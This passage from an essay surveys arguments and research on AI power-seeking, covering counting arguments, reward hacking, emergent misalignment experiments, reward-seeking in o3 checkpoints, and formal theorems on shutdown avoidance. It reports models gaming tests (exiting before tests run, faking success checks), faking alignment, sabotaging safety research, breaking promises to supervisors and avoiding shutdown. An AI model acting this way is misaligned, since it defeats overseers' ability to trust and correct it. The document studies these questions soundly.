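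Belrose and Pope describe work in which researchers deliberately produced networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Some had parameters quite close to those of an ordinarily trained network that got 98.5% of new cases right. So bad solutions do exist, but training clearly doesn't choose at random from everything that fits the data.

The result of counting possible goals also depends on how one lists them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which involves a circle and an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on it. If you draw a random straight line from one point on the circle to another, the chance that it is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how you choose the line. The chance is 1/3 if you choose the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius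 and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc. Each method spreads probability evenly, but over a different set of possibilities. Nobody knows which way of listing goals resembles what training does.

Defenders of counting have a good answer to the addition example, which is to weight each possibility by its simplicity, because more settings of a network's parameters produce simple functions than complicated ones. Addition is far simpler than a table of arbitrary answers, so weighted counting correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. But the defenders don't think simplicity similarly favours goals that are good for people.

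They also point out that a network that has only memorised its training sums will fail when someone adds new ones, and training will then correct it. A capable schemer, however, would pass the new tests too, because its goal gives it a reason to.

In one of the more reassuring experiments, a game-playing system trained on levels where a coin always lay at the far right learned to run right, whether or not the coin was there. Langosco and colleagues fixed this by moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training levels. Countless strange rules would have fitted those levels too, but the system learned to go for the coin. So training can sometimes instil the goal it rewards. But this system did not know it was being trained, so the experiment provides little evidence about one that does.

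Belrose and Pope also doubt that AI systems have goals in the sense that the counting argument requires. They see a goal as a way of describing a pattern of behaviour. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation, estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest estimate. Making it search more plans wouldn't lead it to blackmail the hospital's administrator. It would be more likely to find a plan that fools the estimator, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating.

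They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, which is much more confident than their argument justifies. Refuting one reason to expect scheming doesn't show that it is nearly impossible, and they only briefly give positive reasons for thinking it is.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes a more moderate view in the discussion below the post. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs. Yet most such animals have legs, because evolution selects for them. We don't know how hard it would be to make a training process that selects as strongly for not killing people. Counting is good evidence that something has to select for good goals, but we have to study training to learn whether it does so.

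### The analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on a comparison with natural selection, which "trained" our ancestors only on how well they passed on their genes. It produced people who want things like sweet food and sex, which used to go along with having descendants. Now that people have more options, they use calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. So a process can select strongly for one thing and produce minds that want something else, and the difference may not show until those minds gain new abilities.

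Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems trained by anything like current methods to end up with preferences very different from ours. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that their case is closer to an extended metaphor than to an argument, and offers no theory that data could refute.

The analogy with evolution shows that the problem is possible, but it is weaker as a prediction because natural selection couldn't examine a brain or design a new test. Developers can examine a model and design new tests, such as moving the coin, but they can correct only the problems they notice.

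Belrose and Pope discuss a similar puzzle, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, about whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. Where nearly all small black dots are flies, both descriptions fit the frog's behaviour equally well. Belrose and Pope think the question need not have a precise answer, and that training only has to produce systems that behave properly in the situations they are likely to meet. That is reasonable while those situations stay roughly the same. But a superintelligence would have options that no earlier system had, just as contraception gave people an option that their ancestors lacked.

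### Wrong scores and wrong lessons

Training can go wrong because the score doesn't measure what people care about, a problem called *reward mis-specification*. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces it to the need to compress complicated human values into something as simple as one number or a pass mark. Thorstad describes an agent that lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its score depended on the red brick's height, so it learned to stand that brick on end.

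In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours because testing drugs on the whole population is the fastest way to find a cure.

*Goal misgeneralisation* can happen even when the score is right. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a game where it had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only opening chests earned points. If a level has 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that wants keys for their own sake and an agent that wants open chests will both collect all three keys. As long as both then use their keys, they get the same score, so training doesn't favour either goal. If a level has 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent that wants open chests has no use for a fourth key, but an agent that wants keys will keep collecting. When Langosco's team gave their agent levels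 with plenty of keys, it collected keys and neglected the chests.

Keys were originally useful only as a means, but training made the agent seek them for their own sake. Carlsmith thinks training might do the same with power.

These experiments date from about 2017 to 2022 and involved small systems trained only on a simple task. Thorstad argues that they tell us little about language models, which are trained on text about nearly everything and can explain why it would be silly to hoard keys. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked if it would give everyone tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

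That is good evidence against the old idea that a machine would take every instruction literally. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do, because a model can understand what people want without caring about it.

### How bad would the goals have to be?

Slightly wrong goals, like Thorstad's example of caring a little too much about green tea, wouldn't be enough for a catastrophe. He calls the two kinds of misalignment that could be enough *catastrophic underweighting* and *rapid swamping*.

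For example, suppose an agent values each paperclip at 1 and the disempowerment of humanity at −10. It would disempower us for 11 paperclips, which is catastrophic underweighting. Another agent values our disempowerment at −1 million. It would leave us alone if disempowering us gained it 100,000 extra paperclips, but would disempower us for 10 million, which is rapid swamping. If paperclips stopped adding value after the first thousand, the second agent would never disempower us for them, however many it could make.

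Thorstad says that no known example of misgeneralisation comes close to either rapid swamping or underweighting. He is right that people who predict catastrophe have to explain why goals would go so badly wrong. But rapid swamping depends partly on what an agent can achieve. An agent that can make only 100,000 paperclips might pass every test honestly, then become dangerous with the same values once it can make 10 million. So the lack of examples among weaker systems is less evidence against swamping than against underweighting.

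### Do safe motives have to be like ours?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high scores, and they think such drives would be catastrophic in a superintelligence. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) agrees that this would be a serious problem if the AI were trying to shape the long-term future, since even small flaws in its goals could matter when it pursued them extremely hard. But he thinks developers should aim for an AI that follows instructions safely, which is less demanding.

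Whether the AI refuses opportunities to go rogue matters most here. Carlsmith compares the motive for refusing to a person's moral rule against certain actions, rather than to a view about which future would be best. An honest accountant can turn down a chance to embezzle without having an ideal plan for the world. The AI's reasons could be quite alien, as long as it refuses in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Image-recognition systems are a partial precedent. They can make mistakes that no person would make, which shows that they don't see as we do, but they can still be reliable enough to use.

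Carlsmith admits that this leaves several problems unsolved. An AI with some long-term goals might obey a rule but find the nearest way around it. For instance, one that refused to copy itself onto another company's computers might persuade an employee to do it. An AI might also fake good behaviour, and strange motives make it harder for people to predict what it will do in a new situation. He is more hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, which could help researchers make the next ones safe, but he still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives to stop an AI that is smarter than us from seeking power.

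His reply weakens the step from "its motives are not human" to "it will disempower us", because an agent with a reliable aversion to seizing power could have reason to want power and still not seize it. But developers would have to make that aversion reliable, and much of the evidence from training is about how hard that is.

### Amodei's more moderate argument

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Its account of how AI might become dangerous is an important alternative to the usual argument from convergence. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

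Amodei rejects the view that AI can't go rogue because developers train it to do what people ask. He says companies have already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat during testing. He also rejects the view that training will inevitably make powerful AI seek power. As he describes that view, developers train a model on a huge range of tasks, such as writing apps and designing drugs, and gaining power helps with all of them. The model learns this general lesson, so it comes either to want power or to reason its way to seeking power whatever its task, and it then seeks power in the real world.

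Amodei thinks that people who find this conclusive have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for a proof. He says the argument assumes that a model has one narrow goal and works out everything else from it. Anthropic's research suggests to him that models are much more complicated. They first learn to imitate a wide range of humanlike characters, or "personas", from text that people have written. Later training mostly selects among these personas rather than creating a completely new goal. It can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out the means itself and discover that power would help.

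Amodei's own argument for danger starts from the fact that training is unpredictable. Models develop behaviour that nobody intended. Some of it will be persistent and coherent, and some of that will be destructive. For example, a model might have read so many stories about AI rebellions that it comes to expect to rebel. It might decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or conclude that it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else. It might also seek power because it has picked up a power-hungry personality, without having calculated that power would be useful. Amodei doesn't think misalignment is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles", but he considers it a real risk.

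This route doesn't depend on instrumental convergence, though convergence could make it worse. A model that had decided to punish humanity would need to survive and gain power to do it.

Critics in an online discussion of the essay replied that Amodei had missed the point, because the advantages of power are facts about the world, visible in markets, computer security and other kinds of competition. In their view, current models don't seek much power because they aren't yet very powerful. One critic argued that an AI without any such tendency would be too weak for the tasks people most want done. Even if someone built a powerful AI that didn't seek power, someone else could probably build a more powerful one that did.

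A defender of Amodei answered with the example of a programming agent. The agent might understand that taking over the world would slightly improve its chances of finishing a program. But if training had shaped it to write code, rather than to maximise the probability that the code gets written, it would just write the code. People, too, often accept that an argument for doing something is logically sound, but feel unmoved by it and do something else.

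The defender has the better case about ordinary software projects, which AI agents now often complete without seeking power. Whether learned habits would be enough is much less clear for a task like running a company against ruthless competitors, where the agent would have to find strategies that nobody had taught it. The critic may also be right that someone else will build a more dangerous AI, but that is a prediction about what people will build, so it doesn't show that training tends to produce power-seeking.

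### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

Researchers recently found a way that training can give a model worse motives than anyone intended. It starts with *reward hacking*, in which a model passes an automatic check by cheating. For example, a model told to fix a program might make the program exit before any tests run, which some checkers record as a pass.

The first evidence came from a simpler kind of training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

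In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking could have a similar effect. They told models about certain cheats, then trained them by reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's real coding tasks, where the cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also began to fake good behaviour, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage AI safety research in unrelated tests. Amodei's explanation is that Claude had cheated after being told not to, and so concluded that it must be a "bad person".

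The most reliable remedy, called *inoculation prompting*, fits that explanation. The researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but its behavior no longer became worse in other ways.

Other teams tried to reproduce the result in 2026, with mixed success. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute used four openly available models with roughly 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. The models readily learned to cheat when prompts described the cheats, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. Models that had learned about the cheats only from specially written documents showed average misalignment of about 6% to 13% across the tests.

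Most of that came from a test in which an AI helps to trade shares. It learns that its firm will give AI a bigger role if one more human manager breaks the rules, and it has a chance to frame one. The worst of these models misbehaved in 65% of attempts. This is fairly close to the kind of power-seeking that worries people. However, a comparison model trained on the same tasks, with the cheats disabled, also became slightly worse.

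In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov gave two models a wider variety of tasks and let them discover the cheats on their own. One model often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and even replaced a basic part of the operating system with a fake that always reported success. But neither model became noticeably worse in the tests that MacDiarmid's team had used. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried and failed to cause wider misbehaviour by telling a model that cheating was evil while still rewarding it. They suspect that their models learned a collection of tricks without a general change of character, but say that longer or better training might have had a different result.

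Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, did reproduce the effect. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. As it learned to cheat, its behaviour also became worse in other ways, and inoculation prompting prevented this. They also tried to protect the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking and defended this view when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their scale of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that hadn't been trained on the documents. So a model can express the attitude its developers wanted and still become misaligned through later training.

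Remedies can also hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, rather than on a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, 90% of the training examples contained insecure code and the rest were harmless conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but this rose to 25% when the researchers asked it to format its answers like code. These experiments were small and artificial, but they show why good behaviour in standard tests is limited evidence of good motives.

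It would be safer to stop models from learning to cheat at all, but that may require very clean training data. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) found that a model could learn to cheat when only 1% of its training examples contained cheating, and that reinforcement learning then made the cheating more common. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested agents based on six leading models, which were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, and 94% of those that saw a teammate get away with cheating also cheated. However, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026).

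### Learning to please the grader

A model might also learn to care about the score itself, or about whatever it thinks the grader wants. This is hard to detect, because a model that wants to please the grader and a model that wants to help its user will do the same thing whenever the grader rewards helping the user.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model is seeking reward. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model ignores both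 the grader's and the leadership's preferences, the two copies should behave alike.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in reinforcement learning. Early on, the copy that thought the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. Late in training, the first copy broke its promise 87% of the time and the other 9%. The late model often recognised the conflict in its written reasoning. This is a problem for Thorstad's appeal to moral understanding, because the model could describe what its developers wanted and still do something else.

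These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so we can't infer from the figures how the released model behaved. Breaking a promise about a coding task is also very far from being willing to disempower humanity. But the experiment is some of the best evidence that training can produce a motive its designers didn't intend, and that more training can strengthen that motive.

Højmark and colleagues can't tell whether such a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. If it wants approval for its own sake, it might eventually try to take control of the grading. A model that wants approval only as a means would have no reason to keep pleasing graders once they could no longer affect what it cared about.

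## Do theorems show that most goals favour power?

Between 2015 and 2023, researchers published four sets of theorems that formalize parts of the arguments for instrumental convergence. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes from this work that power-seeking "is not a hypothesis about future superintelligences", because people have already proved or measured it wherever they currently can. Whether that is right depends on how the proofs define "power" and "most".

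### A world of states and rewards

Most of the theorems are about *Markov decision processes*, a simple mathematical model of an agent in a world. The world is always in one of a fixed set of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, which together with the current state determines how likely each next state is. A reward function gives each state a reward, which the agent collects each time it is there. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. An agent is called patient if its γ is close to 1.

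A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Researchers usually represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave.

### Measuring power

The best-known results come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which reached its published form in 2021. They treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In their model a goal is a reward function R, so they ask how well an agent starting in a state s could do on average across many reward functions:

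POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the total discounted reward an agent with goal R would earn by acting optimally from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into a kind of reward per step, so that POWER doesn't grow without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

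For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In the shutdown state, the agent collects the same reward for ever, so that state's POWER is 1/2, the average of one such number. In a state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there, it can pick the better of two rewards. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so this state has more POWER.

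Which state has the highest POWER depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. To say that shutdown generally offers less power, Turner and colleagues needed a way to compare states across goals without first choosing which goals are likely.

### What "most" means

Their solution is to take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. A later paper by Turner and Tadepalli illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose an agent playing the game can be eaten by a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and values these outcomes at 10, 5 and 0. This agent heads for the ghost. But there are six ways to assign these values to the outcomes, and the ghost gets the 10 in only two. In the other four, the agent does best by staying alive.

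In Turner and colleagues' sense, a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements count for the claim as against it. "Most" can therefore mean as little as half, and every rearrangement counts equally, however unlikely anyone is to build an agent with that goal.

### Two theorems about options

Turner and colleagues prove two main results that hold for any discount factor:

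- States with more options have more POWER. If everything the agent could do from one state has a counterpart among the things it could do from another, the second state has at least as much POWER for most reward functions.
- Keeping options open tends to be optimal. If two actions lead to separate parts of the world, and one part contains a copy of the other, then for most reward functions going to the larger part is at least as likely to be optimal.

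They illustrate both with an agent that must enter one of two rooms and can't come back. Each room has two far corners. The agent can stop in either corner of the right room, but in only one corner of the left room. If a reward function makes it best to go left, swapping the reward of each state on the left with that of its counterpart on the right makes it best to go right. So every reward function that favours the left room has a partner that favours the right one, and the right room also has an extra option.

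Few real environments contain such exact copies. Turner and colleagues need only a weaker condition for extremely patient agents, which care only about their long-run average reward. They prove that these agents tend not to stay for ever in any particular state if they could stay in others instead. A robot might still pause in the middle of a room on its way somewhere else. But it can't leave the shutdown state once it enters, so for most reward functions it will avoid shutdown completely.

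The two results don't mean that agents always take the route with more POWER. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one route gives access to three end states, and a more direct route gives access to only two of them. The first route leads to higher POWER, 3/4 compared with 2/3. But for two thirds of goals, the best of the three end states is on the direct route, so the direct route is optimal for twice as many goals as the first.

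### How often would a patient agent choose shutdown?

Suppose a patient agent can enter the shutdown state or any of *k* other end states, and will stay for ever in the one it chooses. The rewards of all these states are independent random draws from the same continuous distribution. Because the agent is patient, the rewards it collects on the way hardly matter, and it goes to the state with the highest reward. Each of the *k* + 1 states is equally likely to be that state. The agent therefore chooses shutdown with probability 1/(*k* + 1) and avoids it with probability

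*k*/(*k* + 1).

This probability is 2/3 if there are two alternatives to shutdown and 10/11, or about 91%, if there are ten. The 2/3 happens to equal the POWER in the earlier example, which was an average reward rather than a probability.

The result doesn't depend on which distribution the rewards come from, as long as it is the same for every state. It therefore describes agents whose designers have done nothing in particular about shutdown. Suppose instead that the ten alternatives have random rewards between 0 and 1, but designers set the reward for shutdown at 0.9. The chance that at least one alternative is better falls to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If they set it at 0.99, the chance is about 10%, and if they set it at 1, the agent always shuts down.

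### Taking resources from other regions

The oldest of the four sets of theorems, from Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, is about resources. The model is a universe divided into regions. An agent moves resources between regions, acts within each one, and tries to maximise the sum of its utilities across all regions and times. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a region that always returns at least the resources the agent invests, and sometimes more.

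They prove that an agent loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch in a region it doesn't care about. If it could use the extra resources to do better elsewhere, every optimal plan involves extracting resources from that region. Their third theorem covers a region the agent does care about. If nothing that happens there can change the agent's utility by more than *c*, the agent will still extract resources whenever doing so would gain it more than *c* elsewhere.

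Their example is a universe made of bits. The agent gets one unit of energy by destroying a 1 and can use that unit to turn a 0 into a 1 somewhere else. At each step it scores points for every 1, and the number of points depends on the region. Suppose a 1 is worth 1 point in the region where people live and 3 points in another region. The agent gains 2 points per step for every 1 that it destroys in the human region and replaces in the other, so it continues until it runs out of 1s to destroy or 0s to replace.

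Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that this is plausible but unsurprising, and gives the example of caring little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinding them every morning. Designers could give the human region a weight of 5, and the agent would then bring resources into it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that the agent still wouldn't leave people alone, because it would fill their region with 1s whether or not they wanted that. This worry is reasonable if the agent has a crude idea of what is good for people, but, as Thorstad points out, the theorems don't show that it would.

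Thorstad adds that moral philosophers and decision theorists already know many ways to limit such trade-offs. For example, an agent could estimate the probability that people would consider an action morally non-catastrophic, and multiply the action's value by the square of that probability. An action worth 1,000 points with a 1% chance of being considered non-catastrophic would then count for 0.1. This would work if the agent made honest estimates and followed the rule. The difficult part is getting a trained system to adopt such a rule, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model doesn't address.

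The third theorem is still useful because it states exactly when caring about people isn't enough. It formalizes what Thorstad, in other work, calls rapid swamping. The agent must be able to gain more than *c* elsewhere, after subtracting what it loses by taking the resources, so effective resistance by people could change its decision.

### Agents that aren't optimal

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that superhuman systems rarely act optimally in complicated environments. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the tendency to seek power doesn't require optimality. It depends instead on whether the agent is *retargetable*, meaning that someone could redirect it by changing its settings, such as the rewards it learns from.

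Suppose every setting under which an agent dies can be rearranged in *n* ways that would make the agent survive, and that rearranging different settings never produces the same result. Then at least *n* times as many settings lead to survival as to death. In the Pac-Man example *n* is 2, because you can swap the ghost's value with the cherry's or the apple's. This is stronger than the earlier "most", which guaranteed only half.

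The theorem covers any agent whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes, and many other agents. It even covers an agent that has no goal and picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random, and so survives two times out of three. A "tendency to seek power" in this sense can therefore mean only that the agent survives in more of the possible outcomes than it dies in, even if it doesn't want power or reason about how to get it.

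What the settings are about also matters. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game Montezuma's Revenge, supposing that the player has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If rewards depend on where the player ends up, most settings favour climbing down, because a living player can reach many more places. But four of the five moves lead to death, so if rewards depend on the first move itself, at least four times as many settings favour one of those moves as favour climbing down. The same kind of counting then predicts that the player will usually die. This matters for agents that mainly follow habits or rules about how to act, like the programming agent that a defender of Amodei described.

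An agent must also be capable enough to be redirected toward different outcomes. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never got out of the game's first room, so no choice of rewards could have made it go further. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, could explore much more of the game. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since people want methods that can produce agents for many different tasks. If so, present agents may seem safe partly because they couldn't carry out a plan to stay switched on.

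Turner and Tadepalli list cases where their results don't apply or aren't worrying. One is an AI whose goals match human interests. Another is an AI that isn't retargetable, such as one that always makes the same choice whatever its settings. An agent that accepted shutdown regardless of its other goals would belong in the second category.

### Trained agents

None of these results accounts for training, which rules out many goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider only the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. They then place the agent in a new situation where it can accept or avoid shutdown.

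Their proof uses the fact that training doesn't constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited, so you can swap those rewards around and the goal will still fit everything the agent did in training. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice in the new situation, swapping the reward for shutdown with that of any state the agent could return to repeatedly produces a goal that makes the agent avoid shutdown. With *n* such states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals in each set of rearrangements, the same fraction as in the simpler example.

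Survival has a further advantage in their model, because the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. With γ = 0.9, staying forever in a state with a reward of 4 per step is worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 in total, compared with a single reward of 10 for shutting down. If the reward for staying alive were −1 per step, the total would be −10, and the agent would prefer to shut down for a single reward of −5. Krakovna and Kramar therefore assume that no reward is negative.

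The result also assumes that the agent learns a goal at all, that training picks this goal at random from those that fit its training, that the agent is patient, and that it can't return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. The shutdown state must also be new, so the result doesn't cover an agent that encountered it in training.

The assumption of random choice is the hardest to accept. Networks that learn to add don't give arbitrary answers to new sums, and an agent that learned to accept shutdown in a thousand familiar situations might well accept it in an unfamiliar one. *The Veto Variable*, which takes a favourable view of the theorems, grants that Krakovna and Kramar replace one idealisation with another. It also mentions POWERplay, a 2022 software tool that measures incentives to seek power in reinforcement learning. Both the proofs and these measurements concern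 much simpler worlds than the one a superintelligence would face, so they don't establish that superintelligences would seek power.

Turner has become more critical of the original result. He now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, and thinks he made a serious mistake when he earlier rejected this criticism. A critic had pointed out that a human who was optimal at having descendants would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, which doesn't help predict what real people do. Turner thinks the theorem about retargetable agents is more likely to apply to realistic training.

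In a 2024 essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he argues that there is no good case for expecting future language models to become an existential threat without anyone directing them towards a large task. He still worries about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects, about competitive pressure to automate decisions, and about misuse by governments. The essay rejects a common use of arguments like these but doesn't retract the mathematics.

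### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad objects that the theorems address the wrong claim, a problem he calls *premise shifting*. The case for catastrophe depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. An agent with a great deal of POWER in their sense could use it to protect whales.

They do conjecture, without proof, that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. But they say they don't yet understand formally when seeking POWER disempowers other agents. Thorstad also cites Gallow's argument that disempowering people might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

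The objection is correct, though limited, and Turner and colleagues deny having proved that a superintelligence would seek power. A defender can reply that avoiding shutdown matters even if it is only part of the argument. People who doubt that AI could disempower us often expect to be able to turn off a machine that misbehaves. If most goals give a machine a reason to prevent this, these doubters need other grounds for confidence. Thorstad accepts that a result about shutdown could support this later step in the argument.

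Thorstad also complains that the theorems treat agents as wise enough to defeat humanity but foolish enough to fit a simple model of reinforcement learning. This objection is less convincing, because the models describe which outcomes an agent prefers and don't limit how cleverly it thinks. Turner and Tadepalli's result also applies to any agent that ranks outcomes by expected utility. An agent with firm moral rules is an exception, because its choices don't depend only on how it ranks outcomes.

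### Dreamland

Thorstad objects that it is easy to make the theorems predict safe behaviour by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless internal states, which he calls *Dreamland*. The agent might count sheep slightly differently in each state. It can move freely among the states but can never leave Dreamland.

Suppose Dreamland has 90 states and the agent has ten other end states to choose from. If all 100 rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, the highest reward is in Dreamland 90% of the time, so 90% of patient agents will enter it and stay there. Thorstad argues that this creates a dilemma for defenders of the theorems. If agents would enter Dreamland, it is a simple way to make them harmless. If they would instead see that its 90 states are all much the same, then counting states is a bad way to predict what they will do, including whether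 they will avoid shutdown.

The best reply is to accept the second option but count states as different only if the agent cares about the difference. Most goals that people worry about concern the outside world. An agent that wants paperclips doesn't care which sheep it is imagining, so all 90 states count as one state with no paperclips. If the ten outside states still differ in ways that the agent cares about, the probability that it stays out goes back up to 10/11.

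This rescues the conclusion, but it requires a premise about which differences matter to the agent, and such a premise can also undermine the conclusion. An agent whose only goal is to finish today's translation may be indifferent between all eleven outcomes once the translation is done. It then has no reason to avoid shutdown, however many alternatives there are. Assuming independent draws from a continuous distribution rules out such ties. So Dreamland shows that the number of states can't establish convergence by itself, but it doesn't refute convergence for agents with lasting goals about the world.

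### Goals that the agent doesn't have

An agent acts on its own goals, whatever it would do if they were rearranged. Thorstad gives the example of an agent that values shutdown at 3 and can get at most 2 in one room and 1 in the other. It will shut itself down, even though most rearrangements of its values would make it do something else.

*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal explanation of the 2021 result, accepts this. It describes the result as a regularity across different goals and doesn't claim to show anyone when seeking power would serve their own goals. The regularity is useful to someone who doesn't know an agent's goals. Tarsney likewise uses randomly generated goals to represent this ignorance.

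Thorstad replies that we aren't so ignorant. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Three quarters of the rearrangements of these numbers make one of the crimes the best choice. But his having the values he does wasn't luck, because his upbringing and capacity for moral learning made the others very unlikely. Adding more possible crimes to the list wouldn't make him any more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues similarly concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

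The old lady is a favourable example for Thorstad because nearly everyone learns from childhood not to rob or murder people. A superintelligence would have options unlike anything in its training, and its values about those options might be much less settled. Krakovna and Kramar assume that these values aren't settled at all, while Thorstad assumes in this example that they are almost completely settled.

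One can combine the two views. Suppose training makes 95% of agents reliably willing to accept shutdown and leaves the other 5% with effectively random preferences among shutdown and ten alternatives. The share that would avoid shutdown is then 5% × 10/11, or about 4.5%. If training succeeded with only half of the agents, the share would be about 45%. The theorems help with the 10/11, but the 5% depends on how well training works.

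## What can be predicted of an agent whose goals are unknown?

Turner's theorems are about agents that collect a reward in each state they visit. Two philosophers have used decision theory to ask, more generally, what you can predict about an agent's choices if you know that it chooses good means to its ends but not what those ends are. Gallow finds a few tendencies, but no general tendency to seek survival, resources or power. Tarsney finds that power is a convergent instrumental goal in several precise senses, but that this often isn't enough to predict what an agent will do.

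Both are testing Goal Pursuit, not just Goal Realization, a distinction that Thorstad partly credits to Gallow.

### Drawing desires at random

Gallow describes an agent's desires by giving a number to each "world", meaning a complete way that history could go. The higher the number, the better that world satisfies the agent. Since we don't know the agent's desires, he treats these numbers as random draws and makes three assumptions:

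- Equal expectations: we don't expect the agent to like any world more than any other. Call the average value of each world μ.
- Symmetry: a world is as likely to be worth a given amount more than μ as the same amount less.
- Independence: learning how much the agent likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

Gallow assumes that a superintelligence would have desires and that they would be something like random, to see what would follow. He thinks it is fair to doubt either assumption.

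Gallow's worlds include the agent's own actions, so the agent can care about how it gets a result as well as about the result. For example, if a machine calculating pi stops to turn people into computers, the world that results is different from the one where it keeps calculating, and the machine might prefer the world where its calculation was never interrupted. Gallow calls choices of this kind "grand world" decisions.

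He proves that in any one-off choice, such an agent is as likely to prefer act A to act B as B to A. Every set of desires has an equally likely mirror image, in which each value is the same distance on the other side of μ. If an agent prefers A, an agent with the mirror-image desires prefers B. So if the only options are seizing every computer on earth and dancing the Macarena, the agent has a 50% chance of choosing each.

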